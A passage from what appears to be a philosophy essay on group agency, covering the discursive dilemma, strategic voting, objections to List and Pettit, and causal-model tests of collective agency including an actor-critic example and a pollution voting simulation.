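How much the discursive dilemma matters in practice depends partly on how often it happens. Each director can hold one of four combinations of views on p and q, so three directors can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The majorities conflict only when one director holds A's combination, another B's and the third C's, which can happen in six ways. If all the profiles are equally likely, the chance of a conflict is 6 in 64, or 9.4%.

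List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, obtained the same figure and extended the calculation to larger groups. The chance of a conflict rises to about 22% with 11 members and approaches 25% as the group grows. With equal odds, a majority for p and a majority for q each have a 50% chance, so the chance of both is about one in four. Only about a quarter of the members accept r, so a majority for r is extremely unlikely in a large group.

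These figures depend on perfectly even odds. List also considered members who are slightly more likely to accept both premises (26%) than to reject both (24%), with the other two combinations at 25% each. The chance of a conflict then reaches about 61% in a group of 1,501 and approaches certainty as the group grows. If the odds shift slightly in another direction, so that fewer than half the members are expected to accept q, the chance falls towards zero as the group grows. The chance of a conflict in a referendum therefore depends heavily on the exact odds. Those odds matter less for small boards, and the chance for three members stays between 9% and 22% in all eight of List's scenarios.

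In the model, members form their opinions independently. Real directors usually read the same reports and listen to the same engineer, so they may agree more and produce fewer conflicts. But a board that holds dozens of votes a year has many chances to contradict itself. The figures make it reasonable to expect that companies need a way to handle conflicts, although they are not evidence of how often conflicts occur on real boards.

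### Which procedure gets the right answer

If the questions about the risk and the guard have correct answers, we can ask which procedure is more likely to reach them. Bovens and Rabinowicz worked this out in *Democracy and Argument* for committees such as a university department voting on whether a colleague's teaching and research merit tenure. They built on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more than half the time.

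Suppose that each of the three directors judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other directors and of their own judgement on the other premise. The chance that at least two of them are right about a given premise is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. Suppose also that both premises are true. The premise-based procedure then gives the right answer when the majority is right about both, which happens 0.784², or 61.5%, of the time. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a director votes correctly only if they are right about both premises, which happens 0.7², or 49%, of the time. A majority of three such voters is right 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

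If both premises are false, a director can make one mistake and still vote correctly on r. Each director has a 9% chance of being wrong about both and so voting for the guard, and the chance that at least two do so is 2.3%. The premise-based procedure does a little worse, because it goes wrong whenever a majority is mistaken about each premise, even if the two majorities are different pairs of directors. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give the following chances of a correct decision on r.

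| Which premises are true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

If the premises are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, the averages are 80.7% and 80.9%, practically a tie. The choice should then depend on which mistake is worse. Whenever a majority accepts r, the same people accept p and q, so the premise-based procedure produces a yes whenever the conclusion-based one does, and in some other cases too. A board deciding on a guard that might save somebody's hand should probably prefer the premise-based procedure. A board considering a takeover that could ruin the company might prefer to vote on the conclusion.

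Bovens and Rabinowicz also asked how often a committee is right for the right reasons, with no mistake about either premise. The premise-based procedure always does better on this measure. For the three directors, its chance is 61.5%, against 48.5% for the conclusion-based procedure, whichever premises are true. Much of the conclusion-based procedure's success with bad proposals therefore comes from directors who reject them for a mistaken reason. This is harmless for a single decision, but an agent that keeps acting on its beliefs also needs the right reasons.

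Adding directors helps the premise-based procedure more reliably than the conclusion-based one. A very large board would almost certainly be right about each premise, so the premise-based procedure would almost certainly reach the right conclusion. List shows that when both premises are true, the conclusion-based procedure improves as directors are added only if each director is right about each premise more than about 70.7% of the time (the square root of one half). At 70%, each director's chance of voting correctly on r is just under half, so the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the board grows. These results assume that being right about the risk does not make a director more likely to be right about the guard. If the same directors are always right about both, the majorities never conflict and the two procedures agree.

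### Alexander and Morley's objections

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusions List and Pettit drew from it in their later book, *Group Agency*. They argue that the four conditions do not in general describe how groups decide or ought to decide, though collective rationality is a plausible ideal. They also argue that groups break each condition in ways we can explain by looking at individuals, so we may be able to explain a group that seems to have a mind of its own without assuming that it has one.

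Alexander and Morley take their evidence from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules govern the accounts of listed companies in the EU and many other countries. They draw on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. They do not offer a formal model of deliberation, so their study can show how particular decisions were made but not how often groups decide this way.

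Alexander and Morley argue that the IASB did not meet the condition of universal domain. Two men chose its first fourteen members and looked for people of similar outlook, so the board was unlikely to contain every possible combination of views. They also argue that collective rationality does not describe the board well, because it withdrew a draft standard when the draft's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own framework, yet left a very similar definition in force elsewhere. Anonymity failed because a few forceful members dominated the discussions, and some of them wrote passages for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the proposals independently.

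Alexander and Morley's most important example concerns systematicity. In 1995, the IASB's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards or lose the chance of endorsement by the international body of stock exchange regulators. Its board copied much of an American standard on financial instruments and approved the resulting text after very little discussion of the details. The members voted for it because they wanted the organisation to survive, whatever they thought of its individual provisions. The board's view on each provision therefore did not depend on the members' views on it, but the members' motives still explain the vote. Alexander and Morley conclude that a group's decision can be explained in terms of individuals even when systematicity fails.

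A defender has a good reply to most of the first claim. List and Pettit's theorem implies that every group breaks at least one of the conditions, so a group that breaks one is no objection to it. Universal domain is also less demanding than it looks, because the proof for three directors uses only six of the 64 profiles, the conflicting ones made up of A, B and C's votes and the rearrangements of those votes among them. Choosing like-minded members avoids the problem only if it excludes these profiles, and three directors can easily disagree about a risk and a guard. But Alexander and Morley have a point about boards that divide into two blocs, as the IASB did over how to value assets. If everyone in a bloc agrees about everything, the larger bloc's consistent views win every vote.

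The inconsistent definitions do not refute group agency either, since an agent can fail to be consistent. The board's withdrawal of the draft even suggests that it was trying to be consistent, although it is hard to see the same effort in the definition it left in place. Giving some members extra weight violates anonymity, but List and Pettit already treat this as a way to avoid the theorem's result, so they need not claim that real boards treat everyone alike.

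The second claim is stronger, and a defender should concede much of it. The three-director board violates systematicity whenever it uses the premise-based procedure, yet its decisions are still easy to explain from the directors' opinions. Violating systematicity is therefore not enough to make a group's beliefs irreducible. Alexander and Morley allow that irreducible group agents may be possible, but they think someone now has to give a real example.

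The remaining disagreement is largely about what "irreducible" should mean. Alexander and Morley reserve the word for groups that nobody could explain through their members even in principle, and they consider anything weaker uninteresting. List and Pettit say only that "we have little chance of tracking the dispositions of the group agent" by looking at its members. For an interpretationist, the weaker claim is the interesting one, because the test is which description explains and predicts better. Alexander and Morley themselves say that a group's behaviour may be very hard to predict from what we know about its members, even if we can explain it afterwards.

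Their example of the copied standard can also support either side. A defender of group agency could say that the organisation wanted to stay in business as a standard setter and acted accordingly. Alexander and Morley would answer that its members wanted this, and they count a member's wishes for the organisation as facts about the individual. The members' reasons for voting as they did in the 1990s don't settle the matter, because both descriptions fit the vote. It would help to know whether the organisation would have done the same with board members who cared less about its survival.

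## Checking whether the members already explain everything

A board may adopt a view that most of its directors reject. An eliminativist can accept this and still see no need to attribute beliefs to the board itself, since one can predict the result from the directors' opinions and the voting rule. Lars Moen adds that directors know the rule and can vote with its effects in mind.

### How one director can decide the result

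Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) describes a tenure committee whose members' opinions form the same pattern as the directors'. His argument can be applied to the board. If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the company fits the guard. Director B accepts that the risk is serious (p) but not that the guard works (q), so she opposes the purchase. She can stop it by voting against p, even though she believes p is true. Only A then supports p, so the premise fails and the company doesn't fit the guard.

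The minutes now record that the risk is slight, that the guard works and that the company should not fit it. These judgements are consistent, so they look like a sensible agent's, but only C holds all three, and two of the three directors think the risk is serious. The real explanation is that B wanted to avoid the purchase and saw how to do it. Someone who read the minutes as the company's judgement of the evidence would miss this. C could also have prevented the purchase by voting against q.

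Moen distinguishes members who care only about the decision from members who care only about the reasons the group adopts. He argues that these preferences determine the result, not the procedure.

| How B and C vote | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | Fit the guard | Do not fit it |
| To get the decision they want | Do not fit it | Do not fit it |
| To get the reasons they want, on Moen's account | Fit the guard | Fit the guard |

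The procedure matters only in the first row. This is awkward for List and Pettit, whose case for the group's autonomy relies on the same opinions producing different results under different procedures.

The third row is doubtful, however. Moen supposes that B would vote for the guard under the conclusion-based procedure to make the board accept p. But the board would then also have to accept q, which B thinks is false. The procedure can also matter when the directors' motives differ. Suppose B cares only about the decision and C only about the reasons. On Moen's own assumptions, the board rejects the guard under the premise-based procedure because B lies about p, but approves it under the conclusion-based procedure because C joins A in voting for it.

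Whether Moen is right also depends on how often directors vote strategically. On this board, a director who opposes the guard can change the premise-based result only in the few profiles where the honest majorities conflict. Lying therefore doesn't affect most decisions, but it can affect exactly those on which the argument for group beliefs depends. One liar is enough in those cases, so if B and C each vote honestly 90% of the time, independently of each other, the honest result survives 81% of the time. If each is honest less than about 71% of the time, it survives less than half the time.

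Moen sets out when lying benefits a voter, but not how often people lie. B does not need to know how the others will vote, because voting against both premises can never make the purchase more likely. But the lie may hurt her later. If the board next considers removing the emergency stop from the same machine, she will have to argue against a view she helped put on record.

### Making honesty worthwhile

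Dietrich and List call a voting rule manipulable if, for some possible combination of opinions, a member could bring the group's view on a question into line with their own by voting insincerely. As Moen reports, they proved that when questions are logically connected, only a dictatorship avoids manipulation while also accepting all consistent opinions, giving complete and consistent results, and responding at least minimally to votes.

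The theorem applies only to propositions more closely connected than p, q and r. Directors cannot manipulate the veto rule, under which the board accepts a proposition only if all three directors do, because a dishonest vote would never bring the board closer to a director's view than an honest one. But under this rule, one complacent director can keep the board from recognising a real danger.

A manipulable rule is still strategy-proof if no member has a reason to manipulate it. Dietrich and List give two conditions that together guarantee this. The group's view on each question the members care about must depend only on their votes on that question, and extra votes in favour must never turn a yes into a no. The conclusion-based procedure meets both conditions if the directors care only about the decision, and the premise-based procedure meets them if the directors care only about the reasons.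 A suitable rule is much harder to find when some directors care about the decision and others about the reasons.

List and Pettit recognise this problem. They say that a group agent must "cope with the basic fact that individuals are themselves rational agents", and they want it to be organised so that truthful voting is worthwhile for its members. One way to do this is to choose a procedure that suits what the members already care about. Moen replies that the members' preferences would then still determine what the group does. The other way is to change what the members care about, perhaps by creating a culture in which colleagues admire honest voting. Moen thinks this would work only if the members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval and actually received it for being honest. But C is unlikely to reproach B for a lie that got them both the decision they wanted.

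Moen nevertheless concedes that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes, and we would need to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. On his argument, then, whether a particular group is an agent depends on how honestly its members vote. A court whose judges publish signed reasons, and have to stand by them in the next case, may well have a stronger claim to agency than a board that votes by a show of hands.

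The argument also covers only how a board forms its view. Suppose the maintenance department reads in the minutes that the risk is slight and takes down the warning signs. Nobody there knows what B thinks. Her lie explains how the view got into the minutes, but the recorded view is a better guide than her own opinion to what the department will do.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen describes a harder case for the realist, a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them vote against this claim because they oppose climate policy, so the party denies something every member believes. Agents are supposed to form true beliefs when the evidence is plain, so Moen thinks we would fail to predict the denial if we treated the party as an agent. He contrasts the party with Linda, who dismisses the same evidence because she does not want to consume less.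 In his view, Linda is still an agent because there are no smaller agents inside her whose strategies explain her denial.

But anyone who knew that the party wanted to avoid climate policy could predict its denial in much the same way as Linda's. Unlike Linda's parts, the party's members provide a second explanation, but the first, based on what the party wanted, could still be correct.

### What "indispensable" means

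List's indispensability argument, a two-premise case for realism, depends on the claim that we cannot do without group agents. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) asks for whom group minds are indispensable, and for what purpose.

Group minds might be indispensable to a social scientist who wants to explain what groups do. Roth considers this a fairly weak basis for realism about them. The scientist's theory would have to explain groups better than plenty of individualist rivals, and by enough to overcome many people's sense that group minds are absurd. An argument of the same form from well-established physics is stronger because the physics has no serious alternative.

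Alternatively, they might be indispensable to the people taking part. People ridicule a political party that contradicts itself, so anyone who wants it to succeed has to make its positions consistent. Roth raises a difficulty with the example of three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from a Chicago airport. Their opinions on whether the train is safe, quick and scenic enough follow the same pattern as those of the employee-owners who considered giving up a pay rise. If the colleagues use the premise-based procedure, they will all take the train even though none of them wants to.

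If each of them gets on against their own judgement for no reason, they are irrational, which is a poor basis for an argument about what people in their position rationally have to do. If each gets on because they want the group to stick to its reasons, their behaviour makes sense, but their own intentions explain it. The scientist's version of the argument avoids this problem because a theory of groups can allow for irrational members.

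Roth also asks how a group carries out its decisions. If you have decided to go cycling on Saturday, you do not normally ask yourself on Saturday whether to go. Suppose the board decides to fit the guard and leaves the job to the plant manager. Pettit says it is up to individuals whether to act for the group, but if the manager can still decide whether to do it, the board has apparently not settled the matter. Being able to predict what the manager will do does not help the company much, because someone whose prediction fails revises it, while someone who intends a result looks for another way to bring it about. Roth proposes instead that the manager acts directly on the company's intention, without first deciding whether to adopt it.

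### Whether the members leave the company anything to cause

Suppose the board votes honestly for the guard and a purchasing clerk sends the order. The clerk's beliefs and actions seem enough to cause the order, so the company's decision seems to contribute nothing. This is the problem of causal exclusion, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed about minds and brains.

Frank Jackson and Pettit replied with the idea of a program explanation. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules break it, but the temperature of the water makes it almost certain that some molecules will. Likewise, the company's decision made it almost certain that somebody would send the order, because if the clerk had been ill, a colleague would have sent it.

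List and Peter Menzies give the decision a more direct role. On their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect. The effect occurs in the closest possible situations where the cause is present, and does not occur in the closest ones where it is absent. If the board had voted against the guard, nobody would have ordered it, but once the board had voted for it, a colleague would have sent the order if this clerk had not. The decision therefore made a difference and the clerk's action did not. In a firm where nobody would notice a missing order, the clerk's action would have made a difference too.

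Moen accepts Jackson and Pettit's view that coarse and fine explanations can complement each other. He objects only that strategic voting often makes the coarse explanation unreliable for groups.

These replies probably solve the exclusion problem, but they do not show that the company is an agent. The temperature explains why the flask cracked, but that does not make the flask an agent. An eliminativist can also point out that all the purchasing staff intend to carry out whatever the board decides, which is a better rival explanation than the clerk's action. This fact about the members would still hold if the clerk were ill, just as the company's decision would.

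### Three ways to call group agents fictions

In 2014, Pettit answered three charges that group agents are fictions. The first is that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that its members do. Pettit replied that this cannot be right when a group holds a view that few or none of its members hold, as can happen with the employee-owners.

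The second charge comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a group can speak only through a person or committee authorised to represent it, so the group's will is really the will of that representative. This is true of a group under a dictator. For committees, Hobbes relied on majority voting, but Pettit objects that majority votes on connected questions may contradict each other.

The third charge is that group agents are useful fictions in a theory. Scholars of international relations, for instance, often model states as agents without believing that they are. Pettit answers that we cannot replace the model with a theory of individuals, because the attitudes it describes do not belong to any individual.

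In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen accepts that majorities can conflict but rejects this last answer. There may be no member who holds the full set of views that the group adopts, but all the reasoning that leads to it happens in members' heads, and members choose the agenda. Moen appeals to Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Pettit's first two answers succeed, but the third assumes that an account of the members would fail, which is the point in dispute.

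### Replacing the group with roles and shared goals

Kirk Ludwig argues that only individuals are agents, and he tries to explain what groups do in terms of their members. If two people carry a sofa upstairs, "they carried the sofa" means that each of them helped to bring about one event, and it doesn't refer to a third agent. Companies are more complicated because most of their members do nothing when the company signs a contract. Ludwig's explanation is that people accept rules under which the finance director's signature counts as the company's, so the director acts as a proxy for the rest. Since different people can fill a role at different times, the company can keep a contract after everyone who negotiated it has left.

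Ludwig's reduction can account for views that no member holds. "The board believes that the guard works" could mean that the directors followed a certain procedure, and that they and the staff treat its result as settled for company business. But List and Pettit think the same roles, rules and votes determine what the group believes, so both sides could agree on all of these facts. The reduction gives us a reason not to count the company as something in addition to its members, but it does not show that we could predict the company's conduct as well without attributing beliefs to it.

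Spiegel also rejects group agents, drawing on Tomasello's comparisons of children and chimpanzees. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees hunting monkeys together are each trying to catch the monkey for themselves, whereas human partners form a common goal and take on roles in pursuing it. He thinks our ancestors began to cooperate this way in small groups about two million years ago, and that from about 150,000 years ago people could also cooperate with strangers who shared their culture's conventions. Spiegel argues that this account explains human groups and their norms through individuals' abilities and mutual knowledge, and she reads Tomasello's references to a plural "we" as shorthand.

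Spiegel denies that members are to a group what neurons are to a mind. Nobody has a scientific theory that derives thoughts from neurons, but social scientists can already explain much collective behaviour from what individuals do. She adds that when majority votes conflict, the members can adjust the rule until most of them accept the result, which requires no group mind. She also considers it unfair to punish companies. US regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, and she points out that the cost may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations.

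The developmental evidence supports the view that groups contain no mysterious extra ingredient, a view List and Pettit also accept. But it is about how people came to cooperate and does not test competing predictions of what a particular company will do. Spiegel compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, which physicists can reduce to the statistics of particles. Yet physicists still use temperature and regard it as real. Her objection to fines may be a good reason to punish companies differently, but it does not show whether companies have goals.

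### Comparing the two explanations

An observer could compare the two explanations fairly by basing both on the same evidence up to a certain date and checking which better predicts what the company does next. The member-level account may use people's opinions, aims and roles, and the voting rules. The group-level account attributes beliefs and goals to the company, inferred from its records and past conduct. If both predict equally well, the member-level account is preferable because it assumes one fewer agent.

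| What to look at | Favours the group-level explanation | Favours the member-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same directors adopt a new voting procedure | Decisions change as the procedure would lead us to expect | Decisions still follow what the directors privately want |
| Most directors accept the reasons for a decision they oppose | The reasons pass, and the company carries out the decision | A reason fails, although most directors privately believe it |
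| An earlier view becomes inconvenient | The company keeps acting on it until new evidence comes in | Directors drop it as soon as they want another result |
| New people arrive with different aims | The company continues to pursue its goals | Its conduct changes to suit them |
| An order goes missing | Somebody notices and tries again | Nothing happens unless one particular person cares |

The second row is informative but may require years of minutes, because majorities on a small board seldom conflict.

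Each explanation can also be right about a different stage. If B admits why she voted against p, her strategy explains the vote better than any company belief does. If the company then refuses guards for similar machines because "the risk is slight", and keeps doing so after B has retired, the false view has become part of how the company represents its surroundings.

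## Measuring collective agency with causal models

A company-level explanation and a member-level explanation may both fit everything a company has done so far, but they are more likely to predict different behaviour when something changes, such as a tax or a rule for counting votes. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use such changes in a mathematical test. They count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, in which one decision-maker pursues one goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including after somebody intervenes. They mainly worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of them has, but the test applies equally to voters or employees.

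This approach is a form of interpretationism, because a group's agency depends on how well the simpler model predicts. It is more precise than asking whether talking about what the group wants is helpful, because anyone using the approach has to say which changes the model should cover and what would count as a correct prediction.

### From a mouse to a group

A causal model lists variables and shows which affect which, so you can work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them. In a causal game, some of the variables are decisions, and each decision-maker has a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for it.

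*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other one. If it heads right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30% of the time.

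Every variable in the game also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mouse's mechanism is its policy of heading right, and the cheese's mechanism is the 90% chance that it is on the right. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will still head right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will start heading left. Kenton and colleagues take this response of one mechanism to a change in another as the mark of an agent. A firm would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

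Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a stricter condition, called best response. The decision-maker must choose a policy that maximizes its expected utility, given how everything else works. It must do so in every situation the model covers, since it could choose an ideal policy for the actual situation by luck.

Even this condition is too easy to meet, because one can choose a utility that fits whatever the system does. Suppose we claim that the rock has a utility of five whatever happens. All its options are then equally good, so anything it does is a best response, and the claim predicts nothing about its behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could likewise credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°, with the goal of setting the room to 20°.

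Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two situations even though its immediate inputs are the same. This excludes the rock, but the requirement is still weak. A firm that changed its prices in response to its competitors' prices, but in no sensible pattern, would meet it if assigned a constant utility. Calling the firm an agent is informative only if its utility also rules out some behaviour.

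The remaining step is to get from a model of the members to a model of the group, using causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the behavior of a more detailed one, including under interventions. In an example from *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), advertisements affect everyone within a group of voters equally, so a model of their effects can record each group's total vote and leave out the individual voters.

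A researcher can predict the result of a change by making it in the detailed model and then summarising what happens, or by summarising the change first and making it in the simpler model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains abstraction as the requirement that both methods always give the same result.

### The definitions

In the definitions below, a context fixes every mechanism except the decision-maker's own.

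- Best response: a policy is a best response for utility U in a context if no other available policy gives a higher expected value of U.
- Agent: a decision-maker is an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response in every context.
- Non-trivial agent: an agent is non-trivial if there are two contexts in which its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs.
- Mechanised abstraction: let τ translate outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simpler one, and let ω do the same for changes to mechanisms. The simpler model is an abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers, τ(the outcome after y) has the same probabilities as the simpler model's outcome after ω(y). Making no change counts as one of the cases.
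- Strong mechanised abstraction: in addition, some change in the detailed model corresponds to every possible setting of the simpler model's mechanisms.

On this account, a group is a collective agent if an abstraction of this kind represents its members' decisions as the decisions of a single non-trivial agent.

Members can share a goal and still fail the test for collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players with the same utility, who could be two departments choosing between old and new software. The utility is 1 if both choose the old software, 2 if both choose the new, and 0 if they choose differently. Once both use the old software, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it indefinitely. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new software, so the one-agent model misses an outcome that the two departments could reach. The model would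 succeed if each department assumed that the other would adapt to its choice. Whether the two form a collective agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as on what they want.

### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic algorithm is a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. In the causal game, the actor's utility is the estimate for the action it picks, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward. The pair seems to pursue the reward, even though neither has the reward itself as its utility.

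Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time and action 0 does 20% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10% of the time. An accurate critic estimates the chance of a reward at 74% for action 1 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% for action 0, so the actor picks action 1. If somebody swaps the two states' chances of reward, the accurate critic's estimates swap too, and the actor picks action 0. If the critic kept its old estimates, the actor would still pick action 1, because the actor responds to the reward only through the critic.

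A single agent seeking the reward would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of these probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model. Their result solves a puzzle about such systems' incentives. According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano had noticed that an apparently reasonable diagram, with the critic as the only agent, implied that the system was not trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues proposed a two-agent diagram and suggested a one-agent version, but did not show why the latter was legitimate.

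The proof covers a single decision and assumes that the critic estimates both actions correctly. The critic's utility does not guarantee this, because it penalises only errors about the action the actor picks. In the original example, a critic that wrongly put action 1 at 10% would incur no penalty as long as the actor kept picking action 0, and the pair would keep missing the better option. A company could miss better projects in the same way if it judged its analysts only on their forecasts for projects that went ahead.

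The one-agent model also does not represent the critic, so it cannot predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the estimates. It covers only the situational half of robustness, which concerns changes in the pair's surroundings.

### When no agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out collective agents in some cases. Suppose a simpler model represents several parts of a system as one decision-maker. That decision-maker cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

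- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- It keeps all the information about the decision-maker's inputs, so that two different inputs never look the same.
- Each part follows a rule that stays fixed whatever any other mechanism does.

The proof takes any two contexts in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some change to the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both contexts, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The simpler model keeps the inputs distinct, so its decision-maker must also respond to them in the same way. A non-trivial agent would have to behave differently in at least two contexts, so this decision-maker is not one.

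The condition about inputs is necessary because leaving out information can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a drinks machine might give tea for one button and coffee for another, while the model records only that somebody pressed a button. If the office staff start to prefer coffee, the machine will seem to have changed its policy.

A fixed rule can be very complicated. A chess program that has finished training responds to every move, but it treats the moves as inputs and its rule stays the same. Under the proposition, a collection of such programs would therefore lack agency, however well they played, but the proposition would not settle the matter for a group that included people who revise their own rules. Many people would call the chess program an agent, and Dennett's intentional stance works well on it, so the result depends partly on what Jørgensen and colleagues mean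 by agency. The converse of the proposition is false, since the two departments respond to each other's choices but do not form a collective agent.

### Five countries vote on pollution

To show how one might measure collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest has 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If its pollution is x and the world total is X, a citizen's utility is

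ax − bx² − dX².

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes each extra unit less beneficial, and the third is the harm from the world's pollution. The values of a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

The simulation then reduces the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and computes the new equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own vote. The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one agent, whose utility has the same form but its own values A, B and D. The agent's best response is x = A/2B − (D/B)X, so it pollutes less when the world total is higher.

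Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 further sets. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes and always predicted the original pollution levels. The table shows average errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Error of the baseline | Error with one agent per country |
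|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, and the country picks the pollution level that maximises the total. Payments between citizens make honest reports worthwhile, which removes the strategic voting that Moen worries about. The sum of utilities of the form ax − bx² − dX² has the same form, with coefficients A, B and D equal to the sums of the citizens' a's, b's and d's. Each country is therefore exactly the kind of agent the simpler model assumes. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates.

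Under median voting, each citizen names a level and the country adopts the middle one, which means it acts on the middle citizen's preferences. A tax may change who that citizen is, so no formula gives the country's exact goals. But in a country of a hundred people or more, the citizens near the middle want nearly the same thing, which probably explains why the one-agent model still did well.

Under the random dictator rule, a draw picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's preferences decide the outcome. Each dictator behaves as a single agent would, but neither the network nor the baseline could predict whom the draw would pick. The baseline, which here predicted the average result over many draws, had almost four times as much error as under the other rules. The network did even worse, presumably because it learned chance patterns in past draws.

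### What the scores do and do not measure

A high score shows that one utility function predicts a country's behaviour well, but not that the country has goals of its own, because the test doesn't distinguish between sources of unified behaviour. For example, if the same citizen were dictator every time, the country would fit the one-agent model perfectly, but Moen would not count it as an agent.

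The countries' goals also change with their citizens' preferences. The network is used to work out new goals for each country whenever the citizens change, and under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule these goals are the sum of the citizens' preferences. Pettit excludes markets for much the same reason. Jørgensen and colleagues are more lenient and mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group one might intuitively treat as a collective agent. A harder test would keep the countries' goals fixed while the citizens changed and check whether the predictions still held.

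An eliminativist could accept all three scores. The baseline assumes that nothing changes, so outperforming it is much easier than outperforming an account of the members. In the simulation, the model of the citizens generated the correct answers, so no country-level model could outperform it. The network also needs data on what happened to all 1,000 citizens before it can infer what the countries want. Jørgensen and colleagues claim only that country-level models may need less computation, or be usable where nobody can simulate the members, and can help with questions such as how one country would react to another's policy. These are good reasons to use such a model, but they do not show that it is indispensable, as List's argument requires.

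The conditions were also favourable, because all the citizens' utilities had one simple form and the countries' utilities had the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the changes affected A/B but not D/B, which is true under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule but a guess under the other rules. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. It does not show that real countries are 95% of the way to being agents.

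A more basic limit is that the framework does not represent beliefs separately. It treats the group as a black box and tests only whether its behaviour is right for the situation. A company that misread demand and launched the wrong product would fail the best-response condition, even if it was pursuing profit sensibly given what it believed. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition to allow for approximate or limited rationality, but someone would still have to find out what the company believed. *Explaining collective agency* objects to treating organised groups as black boxes and defends an approach that looks at the members' own beliefs and intentions. The framework also leaves out conversability, since a group could pass without anybody being able to make a promise in its name.

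### Choosing what to put in the model

Kenton and colleagues' test for single agents involves experiments that change each mechanism in turn and record which others respond. The pattern of responses is used to identify the decisions and the utilities behind them. Because the test identifies agents by their utilities, it counts a person and a robot helper who share a utility as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' test is stricter on this point, as the example of the two departments shows.

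Both tests depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out what an agent cares about, their procedure will label the causes of that thing as the goal instead. If a model of a shop included sales but not profit, the procedure might label sales as the shop's goal. The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. A thermostat would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by their definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, a company's pricing software may fail the test alone but pass it together with the managers who would rewrite it.

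Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They argue that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts to its inputs, and that one can judge each of these properties only relative to a frame, a set of prior choices about what to count. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. They suggest that predictive power might be one way to choose a frame, which is close to what Jørgensen and colleagues do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, add that adaptation comes in degrees, since systems differ in how fast and how well they adapt, and to which changes.

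A one-agent model can still fail once the frame is fixed, as it did under the random dictator rule, so the verdict isn't arbitrary. But Jørgensen and colleagues leave largely open how to translate between members and group, and someone who adjusted the translation after seeing the results could make many groups look like agents. So anyone applying the test to a company should write down the boundary, the supposed goal and the changes the model has to cover before checking what the company did.

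## Judging whether a company has goals of its own

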